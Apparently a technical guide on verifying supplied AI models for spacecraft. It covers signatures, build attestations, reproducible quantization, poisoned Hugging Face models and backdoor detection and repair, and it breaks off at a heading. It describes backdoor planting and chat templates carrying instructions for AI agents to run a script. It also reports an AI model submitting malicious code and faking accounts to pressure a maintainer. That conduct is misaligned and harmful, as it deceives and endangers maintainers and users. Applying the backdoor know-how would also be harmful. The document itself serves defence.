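The recipient's program checks the signature on the list, hashes the files again and compares the results with the hashes on the list. If both checks pass, the holder of the key signed this list and the listed files have not changed since.

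Signers can use a company certificate, a bare key pair or Sigstore, a service that removes the need to guard a long-lived key. With Sigstore, as *Sentry* (2025) describes, the signer logs in through an existing account, and a public log records the identity and the signature. The recipient has to specify whose identity to expect, because an attacker can produce a valid signature under their own account. The documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, a release of the program that implements the specification, advises signers to watch the log for signatures they didn't make. A supplier that doesn't do this may not notice that somebody has taken over its account.

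NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* demonstrates the check on DashCamNet, a model for car dashboard cameras. The user installs the checking program, downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs one command. Because the certificate comes from the same NVIDIA catalogue as the model, it is safer for an assessor to obtain it once, confirm it by another route and keep it. NVIDIA signs the model just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging, so a model altered during any of those steps would still carry a valid signature.

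### Build records

A signature identifies the signer but doesn't record how the signer came to have the file. For that, a build service can write a record when it finishes a job and sign it with its own key. SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends the same envelope and in-toto statement that OMS uses, with a description of the build in place of the plain file list. For the docking camera's converted model, the record and the checks on it might look like this:

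| Part of the record | Content | What the assessor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the finished model file | The hash of the delivered file |
| Builder | Identity of the supplier's build service | The builder named in the contract |
| Instructions | The conversion script, at a stated revision | The revision that somebody reviewed |
| Inputs | Hashes of the original weights, the converter and the calibration images | The bill of materials |

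SLSA also grades build services. The first level only requires that a record exist. The second requires a hosted service that signs the record, and the third requires the service to keep the signing key away from the build's own scripts. The third level matters most here because a malicious script inside the build might be able to forge the record at the lower levels.

None of these checks proves that the model is harmless.

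| Check | What a pass proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the one the supplier hashed | Tampering before hashing; an intruder who swapped both file and hash |
| Signature | The holder of this key signed these files, and they are unchanged since | Tampering before signing; a stolen key; a dishonest signer |
| Build record | The holder of the builder's key states that this process made the file from these inputs | Malicious inputs; a compromised builder |

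### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF has built signing into Google's Kaggle. Recipients have been slower to check signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how data centres load models, found that checking at download is still a manual step.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examines a related gap. Publishers often sign a model's weights but not its templates and settings, which people then edit freely. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would block the attack the paper describes, but open model hubs rarely do this.

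Paulik interviewed five experts from European and international space and aerospace organisations and asked each to rank the security risks in developing their software. Verifying software artefacts, the finished files that suppliers hand over, came top. Three experts named it, rating it 5, 5 and 4 out of 5, and all three said their organisations lacked the right tools. One added that nobody can hold a supplier responsible for a compromised file without tracing the file to its origin. Verifying software after deployment came next, and only one of the three experts who raised it had suitable tools.

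In five interviews, experts said European space suppliers had no shared system of certificates for signing software, and they blamed this mostly on business and politics. Confidentiality also kept suppliers from using managed public package services. Five interviews are too few to represent the industry, and they predate the OMS specification. That specification makes the missing certificate system less of an obstacle, at least for models, because it accepts public keys without certificates. A satellite builder can write each supplier's public key into the contract without waiting for the whole industry to agree. For confidential work, it can run a private Sigstore service to keep records out of a public log.

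### Rebuilding software, and why training resists it

A second team can check a program without trusting the computer that built it by compiling the same source code in the same environment and comparing the two results bit for bit. If the original computer had inserted malicious code, the files would differ. The comparison would also expose the altered library in Paulik's example, provided the second team downloads its own copy. Developers first had to remove many harmless differences, such as timestamps and folder names, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of packages in one release of the Debian operating system now pass such tests.

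A trained model can rarely be checked by retraining it and comparing the weights. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice leaves 100, because each sum rounds back down, but adding 0.8 once gives 101. Graphics processors divide sums among thousands of small units that may finish in a different order each time. Over millions of training steps, these tiny differences grow, and two runs end with different weights even when nobody has tampered with either. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) treats this as the central obstacle to verifying models, because a mismatch after retraining does not prove tampering.

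Machine-learning libraries have settings that fix the order of operations, and a small network trained twice on the same computer with those settings can come out identical both times. The description of training as "inherently non-reproducible" is therefore too strong for some of the models in this field. An assessor can reasonably ask the supplier of a small detector to try to reproduce its training.

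### Checking the repeatable steps

Cesarano and Monperrus propose that a second party repeat the data preparation, saving and quantization of a model and compare hashes, since these steps can give the same output every time. Only training would then depend on attestation, a signed statement that a particular procedure ran under controlled conditions.

Liu and Tsai's measurements suggest that quantization isn't yet as repeatable in practice as the proposal assumes. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF model repositories. They could obtain the original weights and any calibration data for 148 of them, but none recorded enough about the software environment for someone else to repeat the conversion with confidence.

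They then tried to repeat some conversions anyway. For one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on an Arm computer, they reproduced 140 of the 335 blocks of weights from the published information. This rose to 193 when they also used the precision the publisher had chosen for each block but not published. The last missing item was a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds between a multiplication and the addition after it. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 + 0.00495 comes to 1.02 if the processor rounds in between and 1.03 if it rounds only at the end. All 335 blocks matched once they set the compiler to make the processor round in between.

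Across four models and two levels of precision, they reproduced seven of eight files on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on Arm. Fixing the compiler setting did not measurably reduce quality on the one model they tested. Calibration data was harder to reproduce. When they recalculated one publisher's calibration file from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original, and using the new file changed 141 of the 335 blocks. A supplier therefore has to deliver the calibration file itself, not just a description of how to make it.

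A supplier might offer to sign the quantized file instead, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a tampered file. Accepting a near match is also risky. In their tests, ordinary differences between computers could hide changes to about 0.2% of the weights, and their statistics did not detect a targeted change. For the docking camera, the buyer should ask for the original weights, the converter with its build settings, and the calibration file, then repeat the conversion and insist on an exact match. These experiments covered language models, so anyone using another converter should first check whether it produces identical files on two computers.

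An exact match proves that the converted file came from those original weights, but those weights may already contain a backdoor. Training attestation has a similar weakness. If an attacker controls the training computers or the system that signs their records, a poisoned run gets a valid record. Cesarano and Monperrus mention special hardware that signs what it runs and statistical comparison of repeated training runs as possible remedies, but neither yet works at the scale of the largest models.

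If the model is small, the buyer can also retrain it and install the new weights, which don't need to match the supplier's because they replace them. The buyer then no longer has to trust the supplier's training computers, but still has to trust the data and the training software.

### Three compromises of open-source supply

The training software is a large target. Cesarano and Monperrus found that 48 widely used open-source AI projects together depend on 11,508 packages, with about 392 million lines of code.

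**Ultralytics, December 2024.** Ultralytics publishes the YOLO11 models, including the one in the aircraft detector, and a Python package for training and converting them. On 4 December, attackers who had compromised the project's automated build published a version of the package that contained a cryptocurrency miner. It stayed on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, for about 12 hours. The release meant to replace it contained the same code and stayed up for about an hour. Users discovered the attack when they noticed code in the package that was missing from the project's public source.

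According to PyPI's analysis of the attack, the first two malicious versions came from the project's real build service, so they carried valid build attestations. On 7 December the attackers used a stolen access token to publish two more versions, which had no attestations. Requiring attestations would have blocked only the later two, but rebuilding the package from its source would have exposed all four.

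LiteLLM is a package that lets programs call many language models in the same way. In March 2026, attackers published releases of it on PyPI that stole cloud passwords and access keys. A developer whose computer had run out of memory traced the problem to the package, and PyPI blocked the releases the same day.

Accounts differ on how the malicious releases were published. Cesarano and Monperrus describe malicious code that passed through the legitimate build system and received valid signatures. LiteLLM's maintainers said at the time that the attackers appeared to have bypassed that system and uploaded the releases directly. If the first account is right, a signature check would not have caught the malicious code. Comparing the releases with the public source would have worked in either case, as would a rule against installing any release less than a week old. That delay would have little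 effect on a spacecraft project.

Harmful code can also arrive as an ordinary contribution. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that during a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no harm resulted.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The scan, run on 26 November 2026, found five malicious repositories, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The attackers had left the models' normal behaviour largely intact and altered other parts of the files.

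Two of the models had a Windows remote-control program added after the last weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. Their chat templates, small scripts that arrange a conversation before the model receives it, made the model begin each answer with a command that would unpack and start the program. The other three had templates containing instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. Loading the files was not enough to start the program or the script; a user had to run the command, or an agent had to have permission to run it.

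The account behind the first two models created its repositories on 22 November with clean templates and changed them on 26 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five. That day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) still found one of the files on Ollama and identified it by its SHA-256 hash.

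A hash from the attackers' own page would have matched, so only a check of the file's structure or its template would have exposed these files before use. The structural check is simple arithmetic. If the weights start at byte D, and block i starts oᵢ bytes later and is sᵢ bytes long, the file should end at

E = D + max(oᵢ + sᵢ)

apart from a little padding. Suppose D is 6,000,000 and the furthest block ends 5,000,000,000 bytes later. A file of 5,017,470,000 bytes then has 11.47 million bytes that no part of the model uses, and the assessor should reject it. The Windows program couldn't have run on a satellite, but it could have run on the workstation where an engineer converts models and keeps the keys for signing updates.

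### Safe formats and scanners

Some older model files are more dangerous because loading them can run code. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding objects, which can include operating system commands. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers reported about a hundred models on Hugging Face that exploited this.

The safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Its loader also rejects a file unless the declared weights fill it exactly, so the attachment in the November case would have failed to load. TensorFlow Lite files, common on small devices, hold operations and numbers too, but the program that reads them has had security flaws. None of these formats prevents a backdoor in the weights, and a safe weights file can sit beside an unsafe one. Language models in safetensors format keep their chat templates in separate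 files, where an attacker can alter them in the same way.

A model's settings can also point to Python code elsewhere in the folder. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog reported in November. An AI agent published a supposed language model whose files stole passwords if the user allowed the model's own code to run. A second upload, which contained no weights, drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site did disable all 13 repositories the same day. An assessor should refuse any model that needs permission to run its own code, or have somebody review that code as carefully as any other program.

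Scanners miss attacks and raise many false alarms. According to ThreatRoundup's article, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the GGUF files. One file contained a compressed copy of the Windows program, which lacked the byte patterns that scanners look for. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), pattern-matching rules flagged 6.98% of the Hugging Face repositories examined, mostly because of harmless file markers. At that rate, the rules would flag about 228,000 of Düzgün's 3.27 million repositories, whereas he found five malicious ones.

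Düzgün's scanner, gguf-radar, looks for suspicious templates and unused bytes, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. The rebuilt file has a new hash, so the publisher's signature doesn't cover it. A team that cleans a model this way has to keep the original, record both hashes and sign the new file with its own key.

### Hidden ancestry

Publishers often don't say which earlier model or training data a model came from. For 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, publishers named the parent model in 29.6% of cases and the training data in 7.1%, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Some models with no parent listed weren't built from another model, but a buyer can't tell which. The missing history matters because researchers have built backdoors that survive further training, so tampering with an earlier model can affect one that a reputable firm later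 signs.

In April 2026 the network-equipment company Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program that compares two transformer models for signs of a common origin. It examines their structure, tokenizers and weights (Help Net Security, *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, 2026). In August Chang, Shah and colleagues tested the approach on NVIDIA's Nemotron models in *Models don’t have passports* (2026). NVIDIA documents that some of these models started from the weights of Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and others from Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own models.

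Researchers found the 15 models most similar to each Nemotron model in a catalogue of 184. Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalogue but 20.9% of the neighbours of Nemotron models with Qwen ancestry, a ratio of 1.74. A separate method from the company VAIL, which compares how models respond to fixed inputs, gave a ratio of 1.89 using a larger catalogue.

| Documented origin of the Nemotron models | Average share of Qwen neighbours, by weights (Cisco) | Average share of Qwen neighbours, by behaviour (VAIL) |
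|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |

The averages match the models' documented ancestry, but they don't reliably show where a single model came from. In Cisco's comparison, models built from Qwen weights and NVIDIA's own models both had between one and five Qwen neighbours out of 15, so an assessor who found three couldn't tell which group a model belonged to. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as a reason to investigate, because shared training data or design can also cause it. NVIDIA used Qwen models to produce some training data, which may explain why its own models behaved more like Qwen than their weights suggested.

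The kit's natural use for the docking camera is to compare the delivered weights directly with those of DINOv3, the ancestor that the supplier declared. Close similarity would support the supplier's account. If the weights looked unrelated, the assessor should ask for the training records before going further. The kit would be less help with the aircraft detector, because it compares transformers and YOLO11n is mainly a convolutional network. It also cannot reveal a model that contributed only training data, such as the image generator used for that detector.

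## Testing a received model for a backdoor

The docking camera's supplier has provided records showing where its distance network came from. Those records can't rule out a backdoor, so the assessor has to examine the model itself.

### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

An acceptance test on clean images misses a backdoor because none of the images contains the trigger. Adding random patches to the test images hardly helps, because a greyscale patch of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴¹ possible patterns. Triggers usually tolerate small changes, so a tester doesn't need to match the exact pattern, but a random patch is still extremely unlikely to be close enough.

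Some triggers also work only under certain conditions. For TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, testers built image classifiers whose triggers worked only on one kind of traffic sign, only in one part of the sign or only in one colour. Other triggers tinted the whole picture instead of adding a patch.

Assessors therefore rely on two other methods. In weight analysis, they examine the model's weights for traces of a backdoor. In trigger inversion, they work backwards from a suspicious output to find an input change that would cause it.

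### How TrojAI scored detectors

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began running TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors in machine-learning models. The US standards institute NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for it, about half of them with backdoors, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). In each round, research teams received labelled models to practise on and submitted a detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran each detector on hidden models, using machines cut off from the internet. A third set, the holdout set, showed whether teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test through repeated submissions.

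A detector gives each model a score from 0 to 1. NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and teams soon learned to trim their extreme scores. The programme then switched to the AUC, the area under a curve of detections against false alarms. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

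### Weight analysis

An attacker normally has to change a model's weights to plant a backdoor, and the changes can leave statistical traces. Testers usually compute a few dozen figures for each layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and train an ordinary classifier on these figures from models already known to be clean or backdoored. The classifier then scores the received model. The method requires the weights but no images, and it never runs the model. One TrojAI team scored a whole set of PDF malware detectors in about ten minutes.

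A simpler version uses a weighted sum of the 1,000 individual weights that best separate clean from backdoored models. This sum depends on the weights' positions, but the units in a layer have no fixed order. Swapping two units along with all their connections moves their weights without changing the function the network computes. Sorting the weights within each layer removes this problem. For small digit-recognising networks trained from random starting values, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

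Sorting made detection worse when all the models came from the same pretrained parent and their weights already lined up. For one group of image classifiers, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80. For such models, it is better to subtract the parent's weights and examine the differences. The docking camera's supplier says it left DINOv3 frozen, as Church and Nikolian did. If so, the differences in DINOv3's weights should be exactly zero, and the assessor only has to analyse the small set of added weights.

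Most of the effort goes into training the reference models. An assessor can easily train dozens of small classifiers for comparison, but not dozens of large language models. In one experiment on small clothing classifiers, 20 reference models were enough for an AUC above 0.95. The assessor also needs suitable training data and has to copy the supplier's network design, so the supplier must disclose that design.

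A backdoor whose trigger sends every image to the same class can sometimes be detected without reference models. That class tends to have unusually large positive weights in the last layer, so the assessor adds up the weights for each class and looks for an outlier. This check doesn't cover triggers that work on only some images, or networks that output a distance.

### Trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse, the best-known program of this kind, takes each possible output t in turn and looks for the smallest patch that forces it. With the pattern δ and mask m from the definition of a backdoor, it searches for the values that minimise

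average of CE(f((1 − m)·x + m·δ), t) + λ₁·‖m‖₁ + λ₂·TV(m)

The average runs over a set of clean images x, and f here gives a probability for each class. CE is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to t. It is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.01 when it is 99%, so minimising it pushes the model's output towards t. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values and penalises large patches. TV, total variation, is the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values and penalises scattered specks. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) sets the penalty weights λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.02 and 0.001 and searches for up to 300 steps per class.

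Each step uses gradients, which measure how a slight change to each pixel would change the result. This makes the search far faster than trying random patches.

The program then compares the mask sizes. Planted triggers tend to be small, so a class that needs only a tiny patch is suspicious. Suppose the median mask covers 60 pixels, the median distance from that median is 5 pixels, and one class needs only 12 pixels. Its anomaly score is (60 − 12)/(1.4826 × 5), or about 6.5. The constant 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations. Defenders commonly treat any score above 2 as suspicious. A network with only one or two classes has too few masks to compare, so the assessor again needs clean models as a reference.

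The search can raise false alarms and miss real backdoors. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can find a highly effective trigger for a class with no backdoor. On one set of small photographs, the supposed trigger for "airplane" looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a real patch. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) reports that recovered triggers can be poor copies of the real ones, which lets more advanced backdoors escape detection.

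The formula also assumes that the trigger is a patch. *UNICORN* (2023) extends the search to other triggers, such as image filters, by first converting the image into another form and limiting the size of the mask in that form. But TrojAI researchers built test backdoors that defeated gradient-based search altogether, so failing to find a trigger is weaker evidence that a model is clean than finding one is that it has a backdoor.

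Computing time was a serious obstacle to testing object detectors, because a trigger could affect any of many boxes and classes. TrojAI allowed 10 minutes per model, but Neural Cleanse and a similar program took about 50 hours on average. A team led by Purdue University wrote ODSCAN, which drops unpromising boxes early and finishes in a few hundred seconds.

For the docking camera, the assessor would replace the cross-entropy with a term that becomes small when the reported distance is, say, 10% too long. None of the TrojAI rounds tested distance estimators. The closest models they tested were object detectors in which a trigger moved a bounding box to the wrong place.

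### Results by type of model

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each method. Each average size is the total size of that round's collection divided by the number of models in it.

| Models | Round | Average size | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware detectors | December 2022 | 0.2 MB | 0.99 | – |
| Agents for a simple grid game | July 2023 | 0.3 MB | 1.00 | 1.00 |
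| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 8 MB | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 61 MB | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 145 MB | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, one dataset | August 2022 | 149 MB | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, several datasets | February 2023 | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question-answering models | August 2023 | 572 MB | 0.97 | – |
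| Large language models | April 2024 | 12.7 GB | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues list the perfect score on game agents under trigger inversion, but the test measured how strongly each agent's choices responded to small changes in its input and didn't reconstruct a trigger. The perfect score on language models comes from only 12 hidden models. When testers tried the four best detectors on other language models, whose backdoors worked less reliably, the worst of the four did little better than guessing.

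The smallest networks in the table are about the size of those in many embedded devices, and weight analysis separated the backdoored ones from the clean ones almost perfectly. Their size was one reason. When testers kept the data and the trigger the same, detection got worse as the models grew, because a larger network can spread a backdoor over more weights. Size wasn't the only factor, since the traffic detectors were much harder to judge than the image classifiers despite being smaller. A large network doing a simple job also has spare capacity in which a backdoor can be hidden.

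I would be wrong to treat every small network alike, and the aircraft detector shows why.

The 5.22 MB model is close in size to the Android malware detectors, but it does the same job as the object detectors, for which weight analysis became unreliable when the training data varied. An assessor should therefore run both weight analysis and trigger inversion on it. Trigger inversion matters more for the docking camera, because its network is larger and outputs a measurement.

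Each method requires a different kind of access:

| | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Weights and network design | A version that runs in a training library and gives gradients |
| Other material | Known clean and backdoored models of the same kind | Clean images; sometimes reference models |
| Computing | Heavy once, to train the reference models; then seconds or minutes per model | Minutes to days for every model |
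| Result | A score | A candidate trigger that others can test |

The buyer can't get weights or gradients from a sealed camera, so the contract has to require the original model file. The original is also better for weight analysis because quantization can obscure or imitate the traces that the analysis relies on. Testing the original doesn't rule out backdoors that appear only after conversion or work only on a tampered chip.

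### Detectors that don't transfer

A detector's published AUC applies to models like those it was tested on. To see how far detectors transfer, NIST ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the other rounds' models. One team's entries did well on the December 2020 models they were built for, but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's early entries scored very well on the practice models and badly on the hidden ones, which is ordinary overfitting. Scores on the holdout set were no worse than on the hidden test set, so the teams hadn't simply tuned their detectors to the test set.

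Adapting a detection method from images to language took substantial new work each time, even when the basic idea stayed the same. Methods sometimes transferred well within a domain. The method for game agents reached an AUC of 0.99 on one game and, without adjustment, 0.98 on a randomised version.

Detectors worked fairly well on new network designs, but many were sensitive to the learning rate and the number of training passes, which suppliers rarely disclose. An assessor who buys a detector should therefore test it on models trained the way the supplier trained theirs, including some with harmless planted backdoors. Combining detectors also helps. On the December 2020 models, five detectors from three teams together did almost as well as all 17 available, and better than any single team's detectors.

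### Natural trojans

Backdoor tests can also flag clean models. A network trained on images where cows mostly stand on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and a patch of grass then works much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans", although some of the testers preferred "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody planted them.

The testers chose as candidates the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. These made up 14% of the clean models in the worst rounds and about 1% in the best. In some rounds, the candidates tended to have received stronger adversarial training than other clean models, meaning that the testers had trained them on inputs altered more heavily to cause errors. Adversarial training, which makes a network more robust, may therefore also make it more likely to be wrongly flagged.

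The testers then searched for patches that fooled traffic-sign classifiers. Apart from patches that matched a planted trigger, no small patch on the sign worked on more than 80% of images, while planted triggers worked on nearly all. An assessor can use this difference by testing a recovered patch on new images. The Purdue-led team's Ex-Ray program checks whether a patch changes the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes and, if so, classifies it as natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41%.

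A natural trojan is still a defect in a safety-critical part. If a strip of gold foil makes the docking camera overestimate distance by 10%, the spacecraft may collide whether or not anybody planted the flaw, so the assessor should report it either way. Intent matters later, in deciding whether to trust the supplier's other parts.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are beyond any practical detector. Let f be an honestly trained model, f̃ a backdoored one, and D any test that runs in a feasible time and answers 1 for "suspicious". The backdoor is undetectable if

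|Pr[D(f) = 1] − Pr[D(f̃) = 1]| ≤ ε(n)

where n is the length of the attacker's secret key and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. In other words, the test flags both kinds of model almost equally often.

One version of the theorem covers testers who can only query the model. The attacker adds a check to the model so that it misbehaves only on inputs with a valid digital signature. To find such an input, a tester would have to forge a signature, which the proof assumes nobody can do in a feasible time.

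The other version covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a method called random features, which sets the first layer's weights at random and trains only what follows. The attacker tampers with the random draw of those weights. To distinguish the tampered weights from properly drawn ones, a tester would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

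The theorem proves that undetectable backdoors exist under these assumptions, which is a narrower claim than the paper's summary that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. TrojAI's teams found many ordinary backdoors. A tester with access to the weights may notice the ones that implement a signature check, and a control network with 193 weights is too small to contain such a check. The random-features proof also doesn't cover networks that train all their layers, as most vision networks do.

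A buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. In the random-features case, retraining the model with the buyer's own random numbers and clean data removes the backdoor. In 2025 Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that removal without detection is also possible when the correct answers follow certain simple rules, such as a nearly linear one. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a docking camera's model.

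### What an alarm or a pass means

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models. For 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

A flagged model has a backdoor with probability 90/5,085, or about 1.8%. A passed model has one with probability 10/94,915, or about 1 in 9,500. A buyer who rejected every flagged model would throw away about 55 clean ones for each backdoored one.

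These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true rate. TrojAI's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems, which suggests the rate is low. The figures also assume a good detector. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, 90% detection with 5% false alarms corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. At an AUC of 0.93, the best result for the varied object detectors, a detector with the same false-alarm rate would catch only about 67% of backdoored models.

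An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability of a backdoor would rise from 1.8% to about 24%, but only if the two detectors' errors were independent. Detectors often make the same mistakes, as with the natural trojans, where many teams wrongly flagged the same clean models. A recovered trigger that works on new images, or as a printed patch in front of the camera, is much stronger evidence than another detector's score.

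The assessor's earlier findings about the model's origin also affect how likely a backdoor is after the test. If a supplier's build records don't match and the assessor puts the chance of tampering at 1 in 10, a flagged model has a 67% chance of containing a backdoor. A model that passes still has about a 1 in 87 chance, which is far too high for a part that controls braking.

A pass is even weaker evidence that a model is clean if the attacker has the same detector and releases only models that pass it. If the detector catches none of that attacker's models, the probability that a passed model has a backdoor is about 1 in 950, slightly higher than before the test. Assessors should therefore keep some of their tests private.

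### After an alarm, or where doubt remains

If the buyer replaces the model with one from an unrelated source, they don't have to determine whether a repair has worked. This suits common tasks, such as cloud detection, for which several models exist. The replacement has to pass the same checks, and if the model is in a sealed module, the buyer may have to replace the whole module.

Retraining from random starting weights removes whatever the old weights contained. It takes little compute for small networks and is the strongest remedy if the buyer controls the data. But the new model can learn the same backdoor if the poisoned images are still in the dataset, so the buyer should first examine the data or collect some of it again.

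Fine-tuning trains the model's existing weights further on clean examples. If the assessor has recovered the trigger, they can add triggered images with correct labels. One TrojAI team used recovered triggers in this way on language models and cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) also combines trigger inversion with fine-tuning on a small clean set, but assumes that another method has already identified the attacker's target label. If the trigger hasn't been recovered, the assessor can use SEAM, which trains the model on random labels until it loses both its ability to perform its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task.

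Pruning removes units or weights that seem to serve the backdoor. It also makes the model smaller, which is attractive on an embedded device, but it can do a lot of damage. TrojAI scored repairs by fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after)/ASR before × accuracy after/accuracy before

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts it from 98% to 10% and accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, the fidelity is 0.898 × 0.947, or 0.85. In the June 2024 image round, simple pruning did much worse than methods that watch the model as it runs:

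| Repair | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the network's internal signals | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning left the clean models with only 51% accuracy, so a false alarm could ruin a working model. The correction method is a second neural network, trained on 288 known models, that has to run alongside the first. A CubeSat may lack the power for that, and somebody would have to check the second network too. The text of the final report gives the correction method's fidelity as 0.94, slightly lower than the figure in the table.

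Language models were harder to repair. In the last round, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, while the sample program that NIST supplied as a template scored 0.45.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean. Even a trigger that rarely works matters when a camera takes many pictures. If a trigger still worked on 10% of frames, and each frame were an independent chance, it would have a 93% probability of succeeding at least once in 25 frames, which is one second of video at 25 frames per second. Consecutive frames are not independent, and a controller that averages them may ignore a single bad one, so the assessor should test the repaired model on whole approach sequences. The assessor should also search the repaired model for triggers again, since the first search may have found only one of several.

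The remaining choice is to confine the model, which is the only option that doesn't depend on finding or removing the backdoor. A cloud filter that raised an unexplained alarm in testing can reasonably fly if the worst it can do is discard photographs. The docking camera should not control braking while a similar doubt remains, unless an independent range sensor can override it.

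## Checking the model after conversion for the device

The assessor has already tested the docking camera's distance network in its original form, with 32-bit weights, on an ordinary computer. The camera runs a different file, produced by a converter that rounds the weights to 8 bits and a model compiler that turns the network into a program for the camera's chip. Both tools should leave the network's outputs almost unchanged, and on ordinary images they do. But researchers have built models whose backdoor works only after conversion. Before conversion, these models behave normally even on images that contain the trigger, so tests on the original file alone can easily miss the backdoor.

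### How quantization changes the weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on an evenly spaced scale. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, give the usual formula. For a weight w, a step s and an offset z, the converter stores the integer

q = round(w/s) + z

limited to the range that the number of bits allows. The device then calculates with (q − z)·s in place of w.

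The zero point z is often 0, and the converter chooses the step so that the largest weight gets the largest integer. With 8 bits that integer is 127, so if the largest weight in a layer is 1.27, the step is 0.01. A weight of 0.0149 then becomes 0.01 and a weight of 0.0151 becomes 0.02, so the difference between them grows fiftyfold, from 0.0002 to 0.01. With 4 bits the largest integer is 7, so the step grows to about 0.18 and both weights become 0.

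Rounding moves each weight within the range by at most half a step, which is 0.005 in the 8-bit example. In an honestly trained network, these errors point in random directions and mostly cancel. Suppose 1,000 weights feed one unit and all its inputs equal 1. Random errors would typically add up to about 0.09, but 1,000 errors of 0.005 in the same direction would add up to 5. Someone who controls the training can make the errors push in the same direction. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026), researchers gradually moved the weights of a model trained this way from their original values to their rounded ones, and its behaviour changed gradually from harmless to malicious.

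### Models that looked clean until conversion

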